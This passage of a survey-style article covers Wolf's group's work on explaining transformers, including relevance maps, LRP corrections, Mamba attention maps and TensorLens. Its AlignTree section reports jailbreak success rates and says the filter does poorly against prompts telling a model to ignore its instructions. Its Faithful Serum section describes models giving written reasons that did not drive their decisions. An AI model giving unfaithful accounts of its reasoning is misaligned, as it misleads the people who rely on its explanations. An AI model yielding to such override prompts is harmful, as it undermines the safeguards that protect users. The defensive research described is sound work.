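Transformer Attribution beat the earlier methods on every measure, but its lead over rollout was only about one point when the least relevant pixels were removed first. The segmentation result is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a map scores well for covering the object even if the network relied on something else, such as a food bowl next to a cat. The perturbation tests measure faithfulness more directly, but a half-hidden picture is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may misclassify it for that reason alone.

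Chefer and colleagues also computed the maps for the correct class instead of the one the network had predicted. Transformer Attribution's scores improved to 16.04 and 55.04, while full LRP's hardly changed, which is better evidence that Transformer Attribution's maps depend on the class. They then tried using only the layer nearest the output, without multiplying across layers. This version scored 18.01 and 52.43, still better than rollout on the first test, so much of the improvement came from combining relevance with gradients.

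For text, they used BERT, a Google language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. People had marked the passages that justified each verdict, and the test compared those passages with the 10 to 80 tokens each method scored highest. Transformer Attribution matched the passages better than the other methods at every number of tokens tested. Rollout tended to put most of its relevance on a separator token with no meaning of its own. BERT splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the maps showed that the two halves supported opposite verdicts.

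The generic method practically ties with Transformer Attribution on ImageNet, which supports dropping LRP. Chefer and colleagues tested this more directly on LXMERT, using 10,000 questions about pictures. When they removed the least relevant image regions first, the area under the curve was 63.24 for the generic method, 61.46 for Transformer Attribution and 58.64 for rollout. Putting LRP back into the generic method lowered its score to 62.41. When they removed words instead, the generic method (48.70) and Transformer Attribution (48.24) were almost equal, and rollout was far behind at 32.05. The first two were also close on VisualBERT, with the generic method ahead in some tests.

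The largest difference appeared on DETR, a model that draws boxes around objects. One part of DETR processes the picture, and another has a row of slots that can each report one object. Chefer and colleagues turned the relevance map of each detected object into an outline and compared it with outlines drawn by people on 5,000 pictures. The generic method reached an average precision of 13.1, against 7.2 for Transformer Attribution, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. These scores are low, even though the test required only 20% overlap instead of the usual 50% and left out small objects. But DETR was not trained to draw outlines, so the test is more useful for ranking the methods than for judging the outlines.

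### Relevance maps as a training signal

If a relevance map shows that a network relies on the wrong part of a picture, researchers can try to correct the network by correcting the map. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) did this in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* for image transformers that relied too heavily on backgrounds. For example, one had labelled a lemon on grass as a golf ball, and another had labelled a porcupine by the ocean as a sea lion.

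They trained existing networks a little further on 1,500 pictures, three from each of 500 classes, together with masks that separated the object from the background. The training minimised

0.8 × (2L<sub>background</sub> + 0.3L<sub>object</sub>) + 0.2L<sub>class</sub>.

L<sub>background</sub> penalises relevance outside the object, and L<sub>object</sub> penalises low relevance inside it. The weight on L<sub>object</sub> is small so that relevance can concentrate on a distinctive part of the object, such as an animal's head. L<sub>class</sub> penalises low confidence in the network's own prediction. Without this term, the maps came to match the masks, but accuracy collapsed.

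With all three terms, accuracy rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead image classifiers, and by 5.0 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. It fell by 0.8 points on ImageNet, where the background often helps identify the object. Masks from an automatic program worked about as well as masks drawn by people. Since the networks got better at recognising pictures they had not trained on, the training must have changed what they relied on, not just the maps. This supports the generic method more strongly than the segmentation scores do, because it links the maps to the networks' behaviour.

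Paiss and colleagues used relevance to correct CLIP, which often bases its match score on only some of the words. They found that nouns had much higher relevance than prepositions or adjectives on captioned photographs. This helps explain why image generators steered by CLIP often ignored where an object was supposed to go.

Their remedy was to reward high relevance for the words that matter. In one experiment, a program learned the wording around a class name from one example picture per class. With that wording, CLIP classified 63.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and 67.1% when the relevance reward was added. A handwritten phrase, with no learning, scored 66.7%, so the reward mostly recovered accuracy that had been lost through the learning.

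The gains were clearer in image editing. When asked for "a person with purple hair", the editing program StyleCLIP sometimes coloured the shirt and the background instead. In a study with 46 people, the relevance reward raised the average rating for matching that description from 1.17 to 2.29 out of 5, and for "a man with a beard" from 2.92 to 4.28. With the reward, the edited faces looked less like the original person, partly because StyleCLIP on its own had often left the picture almost unchanged. Paiss and colleagues also used the image part of the maps to keep generated objects inside boxes the user had drawn. Measured with DETR, a separate object-detection model, the layouts had an average precision of 26.2, compared with 8.0 for the best approach without relevance maps.

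*Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) is also about neglected words. The image generator Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps, guided by a text. When the text mentions a cat and a frog, the generator sometimes draws only the cat. At each step it computes an attention map for every word, showing how strongly each part of the picture relies on that word. Chefer and colleagues reasoned that a frog can appear only if some part of the picture relies strongly on "frog".

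Attend-and-Excite therefore finds the most neglected subject by computing

L = max<sub>s</sub> (1 − max A<sub>s</sub>),

where A<sub>s</sub> is the slightly blurred attention map of subject s. It then adjusts the unfinished picture in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this during the first 25 steps, while the positions of objects are still open. The generator itself needs no further training. In a study with 65 people, 90.7% of the answers preferred its pictures for prompts with two animals, against 2.3% for unmodified Stable Diffusion and 7.0% for a competing method, StructureDiffusion. Unusual combinations, such as an elephant with a sombrero, still tended to look less realistic.

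The method uses raw attention maps rather than the relevance maps of 2021. Chefer and colleagues had objected to using raw attention to explain a finished decision, but here they needed only a quantity that they could change to affect the picture. They also noted that when the frog is missing from the picture, its attention map highlights irrelevant areas, so the map becomes a reasonable explanation only after the correction.

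### Chefer's later career

Chefer stayed at Tel Aviv for a doctorate under Wolf and interned at Meta AI, Google Research and Google DeepMind. Her work moved further towards generating images and video. With Google Research she worked on Lumiere, a model that makes videos from text, and in 2024 she and Wolf published *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*. They continued to write together in 2025, on video generation and explaining transformers. According to Chefer's homepage, she has since completed the doctorate and was due to become an assistant professor at Tel Aviv University in October 2026.

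## Later work on explanations: corrections, new model types and language models

As Chefer moved towards image and video generation, three other students took up much of the work on explanations. Ameen Ali first corrected the attribution methods, then worked with Itamar Zimerman to extend them to a newer type of network. Shahar Katz, who came to Tel Aviv from the Technion in Haifa, studied how language models store what they learn.

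### Relevance lost in attention and normalization

An attribution conserves relevance when its scores add up to the model's output. In a film review, for example, the words' scores would add up to the review's score for "positive". Gradient × Input, a simple method, multiplies each input value by the rate at which the output changes with it. Its scores add up exactly in a network that only computes weighted sums, but Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *XAI for Transformers* that they don't in two parts of a transformer.

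One is attention, where a token both supplies content and helps set the weights that determine how much of each token's content gets through. Gradient × Input counts both effects, so its total doesn't match the output. For example, if the content and the weight both equal x, the output is x². At x = 3 the output is 9, but the gradient is 6, so Gradient × Input gives 6 × 3 = 18.

The other is layer normalization, which keeps a network's numbers in a steady range by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. Here the totals obey

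relevance at the input = (1 − Var / (Var + ε)) × relevance at the output,

where Var is the variance of the numbers and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the relevance survives. This happens because doubling all the numbers also doubles their spread, so the result stays the same and the gradient registers almost no joint effect.

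Ali and his co-authors treat the attention weights and the divisor in the normalization as fixed numbers when computing the explanation. Both steps then become weighted sums, and each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. In the example, holding the weight at 3 gives 3 × 3 = 9, the correct total. A programmer only has to mark these quantities as constants and run Gradient × Input as before.

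The researchers tested the fix by starting from a blank input and adding its parts in order of relevance. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better.

| Method | Film reviews (IMDB) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Handwritten digits | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic method (2021) | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.426 | 0.675 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.942 | 0.646 |
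| Attention corrected | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.942 | 0.645 |
| Normalization corrected | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.947 | 0.702 |
| Both corrected | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.948 | 0.707 |

With both corrections, the method beat the generic one on all nine datasets in the study. Most of the gain over plain Gradient × Input came from the normalization rule. The gap on digits was wide because the generic method put too much relevance on the background. Conservation had little to do with that gap, since even plain Gradient × Input scored 0.942 on digits.

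Wolf co-wrote both the generic method and its replacement, so this comparison is not independent, though he had little reason to make his own earlier work look bad. Reduan Achtibat and colleagues in Berlin ran an outside test in 2024. Their method, AttnLRP, was more faithful than both the 2022 rules and a gradient-weighted form of rollout taken from the 2021 work. This test was not neutral either, since they were promoting their own method.

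AttnLRP also addresses a weakness of the 2022 rules, which hold the attention weights fixed and so assign a word no relevance for directing attention to other words. AttnLRP passes relevance back through the weights as well.

Ali and colleagues also used their method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They found no consistent difference between men's and women's names. But Western male names such as "Lee" and "Barry" pushed the classification most strongly towards positive, while "Chan", "Castro" and "Saddam Hussein" were among those that pushed it most strongly towards negative.

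### Relevance lost with position

Attention alone does not account for word order, so a transformer needs separate information about each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP* (2025), Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, including Chefer and Wolf, pointed out that every earlier LRP method for transformers had discarded the relevance of this information.

In older transformers, the network adds a position vector P to each token's content vector E. The new rule gives position its proportional share of the relevance R that reaches the sum:

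R<sub>P</sub> = P / (P + E) × R.

If content contributes 3 and position 1 to a relevance of 4, earlier methods reported the 3 and lost the 1.

Most recent language models use rotary encoding instead, in which every layer rotates the vectors from which it computes attention weights by an angle that depends on the token's position. There is no position vector at the input to receive relevance, so Bakish and her co-authors gave each token an extra position entry for every layer, where the rule collects the relevance that reaches the rotations. The token's final score is the sum of the positive amounts from its content and all its position entries.

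They added these rules to AttnLRP and compared the two versions on language models that classified film reviews. On LLaMA 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, the error in one perturbation test fell from 7.63 to 6.52 (14.5%). On the much smaller Tiny-LLaMA, it fell from 8.07 to 4.92 (39%). The paper's text gives 51% for Tiny-LLaMA, but that figure is for a variant that uses position scores alone. When LLaMA 3 predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles, the error fell by only about 3%.

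The position scores alone did about as well as AttnLRP in many of the tests. On photographs, they tended to cover a whole animal, while AttnLRP picked out scattered squares. Bakish and colleagues suggest that position carries information about structure, such as which squares belong to one object. The combined method was better than AttnLRP at finding irrelevant pixels, by about four points on average, but slightly worse in three of six comparisons when the test removed the most relevant pixels first.

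*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) tested Transformer Attribution, the first of the 2021 methods, on an image transformer of similar size, which allows a rough comparison. The 2025 method scored better both when the least relevant pixels were removed first (53.5 against 48.1) and when the most relevant were removed first (9.1 against 15.4, where lower is better). Transformer Attribution was better at separating objects from backgrounds, with 79.3% of pixels correct against 73.1%. These numbers come from different experiments, and separating objects from backgrounds is a weaker test of faithfulness than removing pixels.

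In 2025, Daniel Cohen-Or, Chefer and Wolf proposed a perturbation test in which an image generator repaints the relevant pixels. This keeps the altered picture looking natural, because a partly hidden picture can mislead the network.

### Attention maps for Mamba

A transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention. State-space models avoid this by processing the tokens in order and updating a running summary. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, is the best known. It generates text up to five times as fast as a comparable transformer, but it has no attention maps, so the existing tools for explaining transformers did not apply to it.

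Ali, Zimerman and Wolf found that one can calculate such maps anyway. At each step t, Mamba updates its summary h and produces an output y:

h<sub>t</sub> = A<sub>t</sub>h<sub>t−1</sub> + B<sub>t</sub>x<sub>t</sub>,  y<sub>t</sub> = C<sub>t</sub>h<sub>t</sub>.

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the current token's value, A<sub>t</sub> controls how much of the old summary stays, B<sub>t</sub> how much of the new token enters, and C<sub>t</sub> how the output depends on the summary. Mamba computes all three from the input. Writing out the steps one after another shows that every output is a weighted sum of the tokens up to that point, and the weight of token j in output i is

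α<sub>ij</sub> = C<sub>i</sub> (A<sub>i</sub> … A<sub>j+1</sub>) B<sub>j</sub>.

Suppose the first token enters with factor 1, the next two steps keep 0.9 and 0.5 of the summary, and the third output multiplies the summary by 2. The first token's weight in the third output is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A table of these weights works like an attention map, although its entries can be negative and its rows need not add up to 1. Mamba produces far more of these tables than a transformer, because each of Mamba's hundreds of channels has its own.

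The researchers averaged the tables over the channels and adapted both rollout and Transformer Attribution to them. They tested the results on image models of similar size:

| Model and method | Most relevant hidden first (lower is better) | Least relevant hidden first (higher is better) | Pixels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, rollout | 18.81 | 41.86 | 71.01 |
| Mamba, attribution | 16.62 | 39.63 | 74.72 |
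| Transformer, rollout | 20.59 | 43.53 | 66.84 |
| Transformer, attribution | 15.35 | 48.09 | 79.26 |

The hidden maps are clearly usable, but the attribution method has a smaller advantage over rollout on Mamba than on the transformer. It beats rollout on all three measures on the transformer but does worse on one of them on Mamba. Ali and colleagues warn against using the table to compare the two types of model, since Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out squares.

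Other groups soon used the idea. *Is Mamba Compatible with Trajectory Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) applies it to a Mamba model that learns from recorded decisions, and *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) draws on it for a model that evaluates how proteins fit together. In a 2025 conference paper, Zimerman, Ali and Wolf extended the derivation to other models without explicit attention, including RWKV and Griffin.

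### A whole transformer as one operator

Attention maps leave out much of a transformer. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which transforms every token separately and contains a large share of the model's adjustable numbers. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) combines all the parts of a transformer in one mathematical object.

They use the same device as the 2022 correction, and hold every quantity that depends on the input at the value it took for that input. The attention weights and the normalization divisors become constants. So does the effect of each activation function, the step that makes a feed-forward network more than a weighted sum: if it turned 2 into 1, it becomes multiplication by 0.5. The whole transformer is now a chain of weighted sums, which collapses into one:

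output<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> T<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>j</sub>.

An attention map has one number for each pair of tokens i and j, whereas T<sub>ij</sub> is a table of the effects of every channel of token j on every channel of token i. For 128 tokens with 768 channels each, T has about 9.7 billion entries. Atad and colleagues therefore reduce each table to one number, such as its contribution to the score of a chosen class. Apart from constant terms, these contributions add up to the class score, so this version satisfies conservation.

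In perturbation tests on an image transformer, the best version of TensorLens scored above 0.82, while eight ways of combining attention maps, including rollout, all scored below 0.6. On BERT, TensorLens scored 0.158 and the others scored below 0.09. The results for models that generate text were less clear, though TensorLens always ranked first or second. None of the methods it was compared with was specific to a class, so the tests do not show whether it improves on the 2021 methods or on LRP.

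TensorLens describes the transformer exactly for a given input, but it may not predict what happens when that input changes. Atad and colleagues give an upper limit on the error for a slightly altered input. The limit is loose because it includes the full change in the transformer's output, so even a guess that the output stays the same would meet it.

A more persuasive test used pairs such as "teacher" and "school". The team averaged T over three examples of a relation and applied the result to new words, to see whether it would turn "doctor" into "hospital" as the model does. On most relations, the averaged T matched the model's output more often than an earlier method designed for this task, but it was near chance on some, such as the typical age for an occupation. The experiments covered only models of up to a billion parameters because T takes up so much memory.

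### Attribution and mechanistic interpretability

The test with word pairs comes from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what a network computes internally. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that represent something such as a place or a tone of voice, and circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out a step of the computation.

Attribution reveals less than a circuit does about how a model reaches an answer. If a model correctly adds 36 and 59, an attribution can show that the answer depended on the digits and not on the rest of the sentence, but it cannot show whether the model carried out the addition or recalled the sum from its training text. A circuit can show this, and researchers can test it by changing the activity of one part and observing whether the answer changes as predicted. But a circuit takes far more work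 to find and usually accounts for only part of a model's behaviour. A relevance map takes about as long to compute as a single training step and can be made for any input, so it is better suited to checking thousands of decisions for an obvious fault, such as reliance on the background of a photograph.

Katz's work belongs mostly to the mechanistic side. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, studied what happens inside a language model when training corrects it. Training computes a gradient for every table of weights, that is, the direction in which to change each number. In the smallest GPT-2, one such table has more than two million entries. But the gradient has a simple structure,

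gradient = Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> δ<sub>i</sub>,

where x<sub>i</sub> is what the layer received for token i, and δ<sub>i</sub> is the error signal that training sends back to it. For a prompt of six tokens, the two million numbers come from just six pairs of vectors.

Some of these vectors have the same length as the ones the model converts into words at its last layer. Katz and his co-authors converted them into words the same way, a method called the logit lens when applied to a model's ordinary activity. When they trained GPT-2 to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the error signal in most layers translated as "Paris" or related words such as "Macron".

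The vectors also showed how a feed-forward network, which has two tables of weights, stores a correction. Training adds or subtracts a copy of the current input in the first table, which changes how strongly the network responds to similar inputs later, and moves the second table towards the desired word. Katz and colleagues call this "imprint and shift".

Katz and colleagues tested the idea by imitating its second half. They ran a prompt through the model once and added the desired word's vector directly to one table, without computing any gradient. On 1,000 facts, this changed the answer to the original prompt about as reliably as established editing methods. It was less reliable than one of them, ROME, when the question was reworded, so the edit depended partly on the original phrasing. They also caution that the translations are harder to interpret in early layers, and that they studied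 single corrections instead of ordinary training on many examples.

### A filter for harmful requests

*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2025) applies a finding from mechanistic interpretability to filtering harmful prompts. Chatbots learn to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around this training with specially written prompts called "jailbreaks". Earlier researchers had found that a model's internal activity shifts in a particular direction when it is about to refuse. AlignTree measures this shift in every layer and combines it with the outputs of small classifiers that detect less regular signs of harm. A set of 50 shallow decision trees then decides whether to block the prompt. The filter needs no second language model because all the measurements come from the chatbot's own activity.

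On a small version of the Qwen 2.5 model, AlignTree cut the success rate of requests for malware from 91% to 4%, and the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak, from 48% to zero. It was much less effective against prompts that order the model to ignore its instructions, cutting their success rate from 50% to 41%. This may be because its decision trees were trained on other AutoDAN prompts but not on this kind of attack.

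### Making written reasons match decisions

A language model can also explain its decisions in words, which most people find easier to use than a heat map. But the model generates its explanation as it does any other text, and the reasons it gives may have had no effect on the decision. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024), a study from outside Wolf's group, compared the words that models named as their reasons with the words that attribution methods selected. The models' own choices were generally closer to those that people made, but less faithful to what had influenced the decision.

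*Faithful Serum*, which Wolf published with Alon and Zimerman in 2026, addresses this gap by using attribution to guide the written explanation. If a model rejected a job application because of a postcode, for example, the attribution should identify the postcode even if the model would otherwise have written about the applicant's experience. But if the attribution is wrong, the guidance could produce a fluent account of the wrong reason, so the corrections to LRP matter here too.

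### Wolf's stated views

Wolf set out a general view of explanation in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, a 2019 paper with Tomer Galanti and Tamir Hazan. They treated an explanation as a blend of the input and the model's output, and mathematically defined the properties it should have. The 2021 methods fit this view because their relevance maps depend on both the photograph and the chosen class.

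His later papers, all written with co-authors, give more practical reasons for the work. In 2022 Ali, Wolf and their colleagues wrote that explanations let people verify whether a model decides fairly, and gave recruitment as an example of a sensitive use. The Mamba paper adds that without explanation tools, models are harder to debug or to use where society expects reasons.

The *TensorLens* team acknowledged that tools for understanding models can also help people exploit the models' weaknesses, but judged that the greater transparency and accountability outweigh this risk. Katz, Wolf and their co-authors noted that others could use their methods to edit language models, and hoped the result would be "better and safer models". These remarks concern particular tools and do not set out a position on AI regulation or AI's wider risks.
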